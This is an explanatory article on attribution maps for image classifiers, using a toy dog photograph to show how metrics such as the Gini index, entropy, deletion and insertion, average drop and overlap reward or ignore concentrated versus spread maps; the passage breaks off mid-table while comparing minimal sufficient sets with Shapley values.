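# Concentrated and Spread Attribution Maps: Why Metrics That Reward Focus Can Disagree with Human Judgement

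## What attribution maps show, and what makes one concentrated or spread

An attribution map is a grid of numbers that shows how much each part of an image contributed to one output of a model. When displayed in colour it is a heatmap, and many papers call it a saliency map. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the decisions of neural networks, make these maps to find out what a network relies on when it labels a photograph or a medical scan.

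Two attribution maps of the same decision can look very different. A concentrated map might highlight only a dog's face, while a spread map highlights the whole animal and part of the lawn. People often prefer the concentrated kind. The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) says a good heatmap typically focuses on a few distinct areas and so has low entropy, a standard measure of spread. But a map can fit that description without being truer to the model or more useful to the person looking at it than a spread one.

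### From class scores to a grid of numbers

An image classifier takes in an image and returns one score for each class, such as "dog" or "barbell". The softmax function usually turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To get the probability of class c, it divides exp(S_c), where S_c is the score of that class, by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A map can explain either the score or the probability, and the choice matters because the probability of "dog" also rises when the score of "cat" falls. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw scores to search for images typical of a class.

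Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). This network cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² squares of P by P pixels, called patches, and processes them much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Convolutional networks, the older design, apply small filters all over the image without cutting it up, but their late layers also hold coarse grids, so a map taken from those layers is blocky too. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), maps on a 14 by 14 grid showed which region of the hand mattered but could not resolve the boundaries of single fingers.

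Patches are a convenient unit, but not the only possible one. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) point out that single pixels mean little in isolation, that superpixels (connected regions of similar pixels) can split one structure or merge several, and that patch edges follow a grid rather than the contents of the picture. They argue that changing the unit changes the explanation.

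Most methods for computing an attribution map belong to a few families. Gradient methods compute how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan and colleagues did this with one backward pass through the network and used the size of the derivative as the pixel's value in the map. Integrated Gradients, a later method, adds up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one.

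Class activation maps are built from the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing where some visual pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that total each grid and compute the class score as a weighted sum of those totals. Applying the same weights cell by cell gives a map, M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y), where f_k is the k-th grid and w_k is its weight for class c. The map's cells add up exactly to the class score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) derives the weights from gradients instead, so it works with many more networks.

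Perturbation methods alter the image and measure how the classifier's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by covering parts of the image. RISE, a later method, averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the classifier's score for the masked image.

Relevance propagation starts with the output and distributes it backward, layer by layer, to the pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) required the total relevance to stay the same at every layer. In their simplest rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The paper also showed that several different maps can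 satisfy the constraint on the total.

"Contribution" means different things in different methods. A gradient is a sensitivity to small changes, a cell of a class activation map is a share of the score, and a value from covering up a patch is the effect of losing it. The numbers also differ in sign and scale. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 methods, takes the absolute value of every map and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 before computing any metric. This makes the maps comparable, but a patch that counts against "dog" can then look as bright as one that counts for it.

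### Order, inequality and coverage

Take a photograph that a classifier labels "dog", and four patches from it: the head, the body, the tail and some grass. Suppose an attribution method gives them scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax can turn these scores into weights as well, this time across patches and not across classes, with one added setting, the temperature T:

p_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

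Here s_i is the score of patch i, p_i is its weight, and T is the temperature. The ratio p_i/p_j is exp((s_i − s_j)/T), so the same gap between scores moves this ratio further from 1 when the temperature is lower.

| Patch | Score | Weight at T = 0.5 | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.350 |
| Body | 2 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.273 |
| Tail | 1 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.212 |
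| Grass | 0 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.165 |

As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring patch, or is split equally among patches that tie for the highest score. As T grows without limit, the weights approach equality, which is a quarter each in this case. The heatmap for T = 0.5 would show a bright head and little else, while at T = 4 the whole dog and the grass would be bright.

People would call the map at T = 0.5 more focused. The word runs together three properties that can vary separately.

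One is the order in which the map ranks the patches, which temperature does not change. The head comes first and the grass last at every positive T. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) showed this with a real map from a bird classifier in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. They multiplied the map's values by a series of coefficients and applied a softmax each time, which is equivalent to dividing them by a series of temperatures. The resulting maps ranged from diffuse to sharply focused, but they had identical insertion and deletion scores, which track the model's confidence as areas of the image appear or disappear in ranked order.

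Inequality is a property of the list of weights alone, and measures such as entropy or the Gini index (near 0 for an even map, near 1 for a very concentrated one) summarise it. These measures do not depend on where the weights lie. If the grass scores 3 and the head scores 0, the inequality stays the same, although the map now highlights the grass. It also makes no difference whether the bright patches touch, so a scatter of isolated bright pixels can count as more concentrated than one compact blob. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, noticed that three common measures of a map's complexity treat each pixel independently of its neighbours. These measures ranked class activation maps among the more complex ones, whereas Klein and colleagues, looking at the same maps, would have called them more localised and less noisy.

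Coverage is how much of the object the map takes in, and computing it requires knowing where the object is, which the map alone doesn't show. It is easy to confuse with the share of the map's weight that falls on the object. Here, lowering the temperature from T = 4 to T = 0.5 raises the share on the three dog patches from 83.5 to 99.8 per cent, but reduces coverage of the dog if we count only patches above a fifth of the maximum, the cut-off that Zhou and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects. With that cut-off, the map at T = 4 keeps all four patches, including the grass, while the map at T = 1 keeps the head and body, and the map at T = 0.5 keeps only the head.

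The position of the brightest point is a weaker test than either. With one transformer, Nishankar and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM map peaked inside the box around the object in practically every image, but only about half of the map's total weight lay on the object.

A map may show only the head for several reasons. One is that the classifier may depend on the head. Zhou and colleagues found that their maps for two animal classes, the briard (a breed of dog) and the hen, highlighted the head, and they argued that a network's design affects how much of an object it learns to use. If the network averages over its last grids, finding every distinctive part of the object raises its score, whereas if it takes only the maximum, finding more than the single best part adds nothing. They trained both versions of one network and found that they classified almost equally well, with a wrong top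 guess for 35.0 and 35.6 per cent of images. As they predicted, the averaging version was slightly better at locating objects, with an error of 43.0 per cent against 45.3 when the network had five guesses.

Or the method may have picked up only the strongest evidence. Simonyan and colleagues warned that a gradient map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object. When they needed the whole object, they used colour to extend the bright region to the rest of it.

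A map may also be concentrated because someone chose a low softmax temperature. The effect depends on where the temperature enters the calculation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses a temperature inside the attribution method. At each of 200 steps between a black image and the real one, the method applies a softmax to the squared gradients and multiplies the resulting weights by the change in the model's output at that step. It then sums the results over all steps. A low temperature concentrates the attribution on a few features, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Because the method sums weights from different steps, changing the temperature can also change which feature ranks highest. This cannot happen when the softmax is applied to a finished map.

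### Faithful maps, plausible maps and the people who judge them

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two virtues of explanations that much of the literature had confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies directly to images. A heatmap on a dog's face convinces almost everyone, even when the classifier relied on the lawn.

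Faithfulness does not in itself favour focus. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, requires an explanation to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A map of a dog's head alone is therefore unfaithful if the classifier also uses the body and tail, and a map of the whole dog is unfaithful if the classifier uses only the head. The sign-language study reports a case of omission. Its Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond, while those of a variant, Grad-CAM++, kept tightly to the fingers. When the researchers showed the network only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average, and they concluded that the sharper maps were less faithful because they left out context the network used. This is evidence against the tight maps, but it is not conclusive. A larger region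 leaves more of the picture visible, and Gomez and colleagues object to masking tests in general because networks may behave oddly on images unlike those they were trained on.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we cannot find out which map is faithful by asking people, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. On their view, human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere. They note, without endorsing it, the assumption behind heatmaps that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. If the head and the body count for "dog" only in combination, it is unclear what it would mean to divide the credit correctly between them.

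"Human judgement" can mean a rating or preference, such as how satisfied people are with a map or how far they trust the classifier. It can also mean success at a task, such as predicting from the maps how often the classifier will be right, or agreement between the map and the regions people look at or mark as important. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, draw these distinctions and show in an experiment with 166 participants that they matter. Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ across three kinds of map, but Grad-CAM most improved their ability to judge the classifier. A different method, Guided Backpropagation, whose maps mostly trace edges, scored best on mathematical metrics.

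None of these kinds of human judgement can substitute for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this for task success by imagining a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, gives an example for agreement with human attention. It describes a model that reached the correct answer from the surface and lines of a sports court, while people had looked at the players. The map disagreed with human attention even though the court was good evidence for the answer.

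In the dog example, a metric that depends only on the order of the patches gives the maps at T = 0.5 and T = 4 the same score, while a metric of inequality scores the map at T = 0.5 higher. A person who wants to see the dog picked out may well choose the map at T = 4, and a person who has to predict what the classifier will do when a fence hides the dog's head needs to know that the body counted too. When a metric and people favour different maps, the cause could be the order of the patches, the inequality of the weights, or the coverage of the object. Comparisons between methods seldom show which, because replacing Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation changes all three at once. Gomez and colleagues suggested that focus might make a map easier to understand, but left this to be tested in experiments with people. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that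 there is a deeper obstacle, because researchers have not agreed on what the maps are for.

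## What each metric rewards, worked out from its formula

A metric for attribution maps takes a map, and sometimes the classifier or an outline of the object, and returns one number. The formula determines which changes to the map can change that number. The three maps of the dog photograph are a convenient test because they all rank head, body, tail and grass in the same order and differ only in how unequally they distribute the weight.

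Some metrics also need a classifier. Suppose its confidence in "dog" is 0.9 for the whole photograph, and that hiding the head, body, tail and grass in that order lowers it to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. On an empty canvas the confidence is 0.1, and adding the patches in the same order raises it to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. With this invented classifier, and with head, body and tail as the object, the metrics take these values:

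| Metric | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 4 | Map with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.15 | T = 0.5 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.35 | T = 0.5 |
| Maximum over mean, after rescaling | 3.48 | 2.81 | 2.18 | T = 0.5 |
| Deletion area | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | None |
| Insertion area | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | None |
| Deletion correlation | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 | T = 4 |
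| Share of weight on the dog | 0.998 | 0.968 | 0.835 | T = 0.5 |
| Overlap with the dog, after rescaling | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | T = 4 |

### Inequality among the weights

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequal incomes are. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to attribution maps. They take the absolute values of the map, sort them from smallest to largest, and compute

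G = 1 − 2 Σ_k (v_(k) / Σ_j v_j) · (d − k + 0.5)/d

where d is the number of patches and v_(k) is the k-th smallest value. The last factor is largest for the smallest values, so any weight on low-ranked patches pulls the index down. With four patches, the grass counts at 0.875 and the head at 0.125. Chalasani and colleagues give the index as 1 when a single patch holds everything, but their formula yields 1 − 1/d, which is 0.75 for four patches and 0.995 for 196. The value of 0.67 at T = 0.5 is therefore close to the ceiling, and values from very small grids are not comparable with values from large ones.

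Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index to compare classifiers. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to mislead it, raised the average index of Integrated Gradients maps by 0.06 on handwritten digits and by 0.08 on small colour photographs. Accuracy fell by less than one per cent in both cases. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, this training tends to shrink the weights of weakly predictive features in single-layer networks. Integrated Gradients gives each feature in such a network a value proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the maps become more concentrated because the classifier relies on fewer features. But lowering a softmax temperature can raise the index by just as much without changing the classifier. The index also depends on the image, and digits on a black background produce concentrated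 maps even with ordinary training. This is why the researchers reported improvements over an ordinary network on the same images.

Entropy treats the map as a probability distribution. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, divide the absolute value of each attribution by the total to get fractions p_i, and define the complexity of the map as

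H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

A map spread evenly over n patches has an entropy H of ln n, so exp(H) works as an effective number of patches. For the dog, this number is 1.6, 2.6 and 3.9 at the three temperatures.

Bhatt and colleagues also devised ways of combining several maps of one decision into a single map with lower entropy. For a picture of a handwritten 4, they reduced the entropy from 3.688, the best value for any single method, to 3.208, so the effective number of pixels fell from about 40 to about 25. The search uses only the candidate maps and their entropy, not the classifier, so it can't ensure that the remaining pixels are the ones the classifier used. Their own small example shows the risk. It has two maps of the same two features, and each map puts all its weight on a different feature. Both maps have zero entropy, while their average has the highest entropy possible. If each method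 had found half of the evidence, the average would be the best of the three maps but would rank last on entropy.

Gomez and colleagues proposed a simpler measure called sparsity, the map's maximum divided by its mean. They first rescale every map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, because attribution methods produce values on very different scales. Sparsity is then 1 divided by the mean of the rescaled map.

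As a side effect, the rescaling stretches small differences to full contrast. As the temperature of the dog map grows without limit, the Gini index goes to 0 and the entropy to its maximum of ln 4, but the sparsity falls only to 2. A map with weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 would look even to almost anyone, and its Gini index is 0.03. Rescaling turns the weights into 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the sparsity is 4, the highest value that four patches allow. Two metrics of inequality can therefore give opposite results on whether a map is concentrated.

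Counting patches is even cruder. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, includes a measure of the fraction of feature groups whose normalised attribution exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of a tenth of the total weight, the dog maps at T = 0.5 and T = 1 both score one half, although one has 87 per cent of its weight on the head and the other has 64 per cent.

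### Metrics that depend only on the order

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion in *RISE* to test maps without asking people. Deletion hides the image piece by piece, starting with the part the map ranks highest, and plots the classifier's confidence against the fraction hidden. The score is the area under this curve, and a small area counts as good because confidence should fall sharply once the parts the classifier relied on are hidden. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the parts in the same order, and a large area counts as good.

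The confidence after k steps of deletion is c_k = m(I · M¹ · … · M^k), where m is the classifier, I is the image and each mask M is 0 over one patch and 1 elsewhere. This formula does not include the map's weights. For the dog, joining the points 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with straight lines gives an area of 0.325 at any temperature. A map with the reverse order, grass first, would score 0.70.

That is also the insertion area of the original order. If hidden patches look the same in both tests, inserting patches in one order produces the same pictures as deleting them in the opposite order. In practice the two tests fill the hidden patches differently, so the areas differ.

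This is why the bird map kept the same scores after Gomez and colleagues sharpened it with a softmax. The map came from Score-CAM, a class activation method that weights each grid by the classifier's confidence on the image masked with that grid.

Effective complexity belongs here too, although its name suggests entropy and it is usually grouped with it. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) defines it as the smallest k for which the expected error in reproducing the model's output stays below a chosen tolerance when the k highest-ranked features keep their values and all the others vary. The map determines only the ranking, and the error is computed from the model's output. If we hide patches instead of varying them and accept a confidence of 0.75, the dog needs two patches, the head and the body, at every temperature.

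A low effective complexity therefore requires both a good ranking and a model that needs few inputs. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested this on a formula with six inputs, two of which had no effect. At the point they chose, a third input had almost no effect either, because two terms nearly cancelled. A plain gradient map had an effective complexity of 3. Integrated Gradients had 4, because it ranked that third input above one that mattered. Random attributions had 6.

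They then applied three attribution methods to a network's classification of one news item. All three gave non-zero values to 25 words, but the effective complexity was 17 for the gradient, 13 for the gradient multiplied by the input, and 6 for Integrated Gradients. When they kept only those 17, 13 or 6 words and replaced the others at random, the class stayed the same in about three quarters of cases for each method. Integrated Gradients had therefore found a small group of words that was usually enough to preserve the class. But its values for single words had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with how much each word mattered on its own. One news item is limited evidence, but it shows that a map can identify the right group of words and still rank the words within it poorly.

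Temperature cannot affect deletion and insertion scores, but sharpness can if it changes the order in which pixels are ranked. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) presents a method that divides the image into a grid and measures how strongly the output depends on which cells are hidden. On 1,000 photographs, finer grids, which give sharper maps, tended to improve the deletion score, while coarser grids tended to improve the insertion score. This is probably because removing small, scattered pieces of an image is enough to disrupt a classifier, but showing only such pieces is not enough for it to recognise anything.

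### Putting the size of the weights back

Since neither area depends on the weights, Gomez and colleagues added two metrics that do. They call a map perfectly calibrated if the ratio between any two of its values equals the ratio between the effects of those two regions on the class score. To approximate this, the deletion correlation measures the linear correlation between the map's values and the fall in score at each step as regions are hidden in ranked order, as before. The insertion correlation uses the rises in score as the regions reappear on a blurred image. Correlation is a looser standard than their definition, because adding the same amount to every value changes the ratios but not the correlation.

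For the invented classifier, the falls are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Their correlation with the weights is 0.81 at T = 0.5 and 0.98 at T = 4, so the spread map does better. If the classifier relied on the head alone, with falls of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, the correlations would be 0.99 at T = 0.5 and 0.84 at T = 4, and the concentrated map would do better. The metric rewards the map whose weights are about as uneven as the evidence, as measured with one particular order of hiding, and does not inherently reward focus or spread.

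Gomez and colleagues then computed all five metrics on photographs of birds, for five attribution methods applied to one standard network, ResNet50, and for five networks that produce attention maps of their own. Within each group, the most concentrated maps come first:

| Method or network | Sparsity | Deletion area (low is good) | Deletion correlation | Insertion area (high is good) | Insertion correlation |
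|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 8.54 | 0.0215 | 0.36 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.73 | 0.0161 | 0.35 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| RISE | 6.63 | 0.0279 | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Score-CAM | 5.96 | 0.0207 | 0.32 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.28 | 0.0286 | 0.35 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| BR-NPA | 16.02 | 0.0155 | 0.41 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| ProtoTree | 13.75 | 0.2122 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| B-CNN | 12.74 | 0.0208 | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
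| IBP | 6.56 | 0.0811 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| ProtoPNet | 2.18 | 0.2964 | 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.06 |

Gomez and colleagues found the low correlations most striking. On insertion they are close to zero throughout, so an area's brightness barely predicts how much the score will rise when that area reappears. Perhaps the network cannot recognise a bird from the first areas to return, in which case the brightest areas would bring only small rises. They do not judge the methods by these low values, because the methods were not designed for calibration.

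Comparing the networks gives only weak evidence on whether focus and faithfulness go together. BR-NPA has the most concentrated maps and the best deletion and insertion areas, but ProtoTree is nearly as concentrated and has the second-worst deletion area. Each network is a different classifier with its own confidence curve. Several of them explain a decision with more than one map, and Gomez and colleagues used only the first. They had also designed BR-NPA, with another colleague.

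### Masked images unlike the training data

Deletion and insertion both assume that a fall in confidence means a loss of evidence. But a classifier may also lose confidence because it wasn't trained on images with grey squares in them. Petsiuk and colleagues recognised this problem, noting that a classifier may mistake an oval region revealed on a plain canvas for a balloon. They used a blurred canvas for insertion because blur has no sharp edges that could supply false evidence. For deletion they used a constant colour, because blurring a small region would barely lower the confidence of a good classifier, which can fill in the region from its surroundings.

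Gomez and colleagues plotted a ResNet50's internal representations of 100 images from its deletion and insertion tests beside those of 500 untouched bird photographs, reducing the many dimensions to two. As masking increased, the masked images moved away from the untouched ones and converged on a single point, as expected of images that end up black. But they were already far from the untouched photographs when only 40 per cent of the area was hidden. Blurred images also moved away, though less far. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, and being far from familiar images does not prove that the classifier's confidence is wrong. It does mean that the areas under the curves come partly from kinds of images on which nobody has checked the classifier's behaviour.

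The effect on comparisons between concentrated and spread maps depends on where the top-ranked pixels lie. A map whose highest values are scattered produces a speckled image early in the deletion test. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking single pixels independently when they made their own maps, because slight changes in pixel values can swing a classifier's confidence. A scattered map may get a good deletion score from such swings alone. *Making Sense of Dependence* favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts at the real image and stays near it in the early steps, while insertion starts far from it, with a black canvas.

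Gomez and colleagues suggest changing the tests so that every image still contains some object to recognise. Another remedy, ROAR, retrains the network on images with the top-ranked parts removed, so that it has seen such images in training. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez object that this tests a different network. If the retrained network still performs well, it may have learned to use another feature that correlates with the removed one, in which case the result describes the data rather than the original classifier.

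### Metrics that reward area

Average drop also needs masked images, but it uses the map's values as well as their order. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) computes it by multiplying the image by the map, which darkens pixels with low values, and measuring how much confidence the classifier loses. If y is the confidence for the full image and o the confidence for the masked one, the drop is 100 · max(0, y − o)/y per cent, averaged over many images. A smaller drop is better. A companion metric, average increase, is the percentage of images for which the masked version gets the higher confidence.

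A map can score well by leaving most of the picture visible. After rescaling to the range 0 to 1, the dog map at T = 0.5 keeps the body at 13 per cent of its brightness and the tail at 2 per cent. The more spread map at T = 4 keeps them at 58 and 25 per cent. Any classifier whose confidence rises as more of the picture is visible will be more confident with the spread map.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, took this to its limit. They built Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0. It contains no information about the classifier. On all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, its average drop lay between 0.15 and 0.38 per cent for six different networks, far better than any real method. These are some of the results for ResNet50,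 in per cent:

| Method | Average drop (low is good) | Average increase (high is good) | Deletion area | Insertion area | Complexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 | 22.24 | 75.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 40.63 | 14.10 | 53.51 | 43.99 | 75.86 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 | 42.05 | 78.14 |

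Fake-CAM also has the best average increase here and on three of the other five networks. Removing one corner pixel changes the confidence very slightly, up about as often as down, so even an uninformative map can score near 50 per cent. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on every network, but in their results Score-CAM is ahead on two of the six.

Deletion gives Fake-CAM a poor score on all six networks, because a map full of ties provides no useful order for removing pixels. Insertion is less dependable. On VGG-16, an older network, Fake-CAM had an insertion area of 35.70 and Grad-CAM 19.56, and a larger area counts as a better score.

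Map area alone does not explain the differences in drop among the real methods. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM has the smallest maps and the largest drop, as the formula implies. But on VGG-16, Score-CAM has smaller maps than Grad-CAM++ and also a smaller drop, so the pixels it highlights must matter more to the prediction.

To address this problem, Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, the harmonic mean of 1 minus the average drop, 1 minus complexity, and coherency. Complexity is the sum of the map's values, which they report as a percentage of the largest possible sum. For maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this proportion is the reciprocal of the sparsity that Gomez and colleagues use. Coherency is the correlation between the map of the original image and the map the same method produces for the masked image. Fake-CAM also reaches 100 per cent on coherency, and only the complexity term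 lowers its combined score. That one term is enough because a harmonic mean is close to zero whenever one of its parts is.

The combined score penalises the fake map because it rewards smaller maps, and it penalises large genuine maps for the same reason. Suppose a map covers 60 per cent of the image because the classifier uses all of that area. With full coherency and no drop in confidence, it scores 0.67. A map that covers 20 per cent and loses 30 per cent of the confidence scores 0.82, also with full coherency. Whether this trade-off between size and confidence is right depends on what the map is for, and the equal weighting of the three parts is a convention.

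*Shap-CAM* (2022) has a more direct remedy, which is to limit the number of positive pixels in each map before computing the average drop. This makes it harder for a map to score well by covering more of the image. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls for better metrics but keeps the combined score. It also adds the average drop in deletion, which measures how much confidence falls when the classifier sees only the part of the image that the map leaves out. A larger fall is better. Fake-CAM would still score well on this metric alone, because its map leaves out only a single corner pixel.

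### Metrics that need an outline of the object

Localisation scores compare the map with a region that people have marked. One is the share of weight inside the object, Σ_{i in object} p_i. Focusing the map raises this share when the peak is in the right place and lowers it sharply otherwise. If the top-ranked patch lies on the dog, lowering the temperature far enough brings the share close to 1, even if little of the dog remains bright. If the head and the grass exchanged scores, the share would fall from 0.65 at T = 4 to 0.135 at T = 0.5.

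To compute overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), we turn the map into a binary mask by keeping the patches above a threshold. We then divide the number of patches that the mask and the object share by the number in at least one of them. With rescaled weights and a threshold at half the maximum, the masks at T = 0.5 and T = 1 contain only the head, so the overlap is 1/3. The mask at T = 4 contains the head and body, so the overlap is 2/3. Two scores that are both called localisation therefore move in opposite directions as the same map spreads out.

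The overlap score depends on the rescaling, temperature and threshold, details that papers often leave to an appendix. Without rescaling, a threshold of half the maximum is 0.175 at T = 4. The tail, at 0.212, passes and the grass, at 0.165, does not, so the overlap is 1. At T = 5 the grass also passes, and the overlap falls to 3/4. Overlap therefore rewards a map whose bright area has the same extent as the object at the chosen threshold, rather than spread itself. Changing the temperature or the threshold can produce that match without changing the underlying attributions.

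The pointing game, which Petsiuk and colleagues also report, counts a hit when the map's highest point falls inside the marked box, so temperature does not affect the score.

All three scores treat the marked object as the right answer. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A map that correctly highlights the road loses points, and it loses more the more fully it shows the context.

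### Are concise maps easier to understand?

Rewarding concentration, as inequality metrics do, requires a justification. The usual one is that people can take in only a limited amount of information, so a map with few bright patches is easier to understand. The papers that introduced these metrics mostly assume this.

Chalasani and colleagues, citing a textbook, call sparseness highly desirable in a human-friendly explanation. They give the example of a loan decision, where customers and regulators want the reason in simple terms. They ran no experiments with users. They define sparseness as the absence of significant values on irrelevant or weakly relevant features. That is a sensible requirement, but the Gini index doesn't measure relevance. It rises when small values shrink further, even if they belong to relevant features.

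Bhatt and colleagues write that humans "cannot process a lot of information at once" and cite work in the philosophy of science on minimal models. They did not test the claim on people either. They acknowledge that a map that shares its weight equally among all features would count as complex even if it were faithful. They add that the least complex map of an image would put all its weight on one pixel, and that the idea might suit tabular data better than images. This seems right, because a reader has to consider each item in a list of 40 features but may see 40 adjoining bright pixels as one dog's head.

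Poppi and colleagues simply state that an ideal map contains the minimum set of pixels needed to explain the output.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez come closest to an argument. They cite psychological research in which people tended to regard simple and broadly applicable explanations as good, and a philosophical account of what simplicity might be. The research is evidence about people, but it concerns explanations in general rather than heatmaps. They also point out that the works they draw on assume the explanations are true. Preferring the simpler of two true explanations does not justify preferring a simple map that leaves out part of what the classifier used.

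Later papers repeat this reason and cite earlier work for it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) adopts the Gini index because sparse maps make important features easier to see, citing Chalasani and colleagues. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies entropy by people's limited capacity to process information and takes the formula from Bhatt and colleagues. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of such properties, calls the entropy definition computationally convenient but leaves open whether it matches how people think of complexity. Klein and colleagues suspect that it does not, and recommend either new metrics or a return to careful user studies.

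Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez meant their metrics to narrow down the explanations that researchers then show to participants, not to replace studies with people. Gomez and colleagues had not tested whether sparsity or calibration helps users, but they sketch a way to do so. Researchers would give people maps from several methods, ask them to predict the network's output, rank the methods by how much they help, and see which metric produces the same ranking. Gomez and colleagues expected the differences between methods to be hard to detect, because the studies they knew of had found that even having a map made little difference.

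## Why the smallest sufficient set of patches can omit evidence the model uses

Poppi and colleagues described the ideal map as the minimum set of pixels needed to explain the output. To make this exact, write f(N) for the classifier's confidence in its predicted class when only the patches in N are visible, and f(x) for its confidence on the whole image. N is a minimal sufficient set if

f(N) ≥ P · f(x), and f(M) < P · f(x) for every proper subset M of N

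where P is a fraction that the researcher chooses. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, set it at 0.9. "Minimal" means only that no smaller set inside N would do. The same image may have another minimal set elsewhere, larger or smaller.

Anyone who can run the classifier can check the first condition by hiding everything outside N and measuring the confidence. An ordinary heatmap offers no such guarantee. But the definition places no condition on the patches outside N, and the classifier may be using those too.

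### Two classifiers with the same attribution map

Another invented classifier is given the dog photograph, now divided into just three patches (head, body and grass). Its confidence is 0.9 if the head, the body or both are visible, and the grass adds 0.1. The whole photograph gets 1.0, so with P = 0.9 a set has to reach 0.9. The head and the body each reach this alone. The head and grass together reach 1.0, but they are not minimal because the head is enough. The minimal sets are therefore {head} and {body}. Each omits the grass and the other part of the dog, although the confidence depends on all three patches.

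Shapley values give a different answer. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. For an image, we reveal the patches one by one, note how much the confidence rises when patch i appears, and average this rise over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of patches, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The head adds 0.9 in the half of the orders where it appears before the body and nothing in the other half, so its value is 0.45. The body's value is also 0.45. The grass adds 0.1 in every order, so its value is 0.1.

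Now compare this "either" classifier with a "both" classifier, which gives 0.9 only if the head and body are both visible, and again adds 0.1 for the grass:

| | "Either" classifier | "Both" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, whole photograph | 1.0 | 1.0 |
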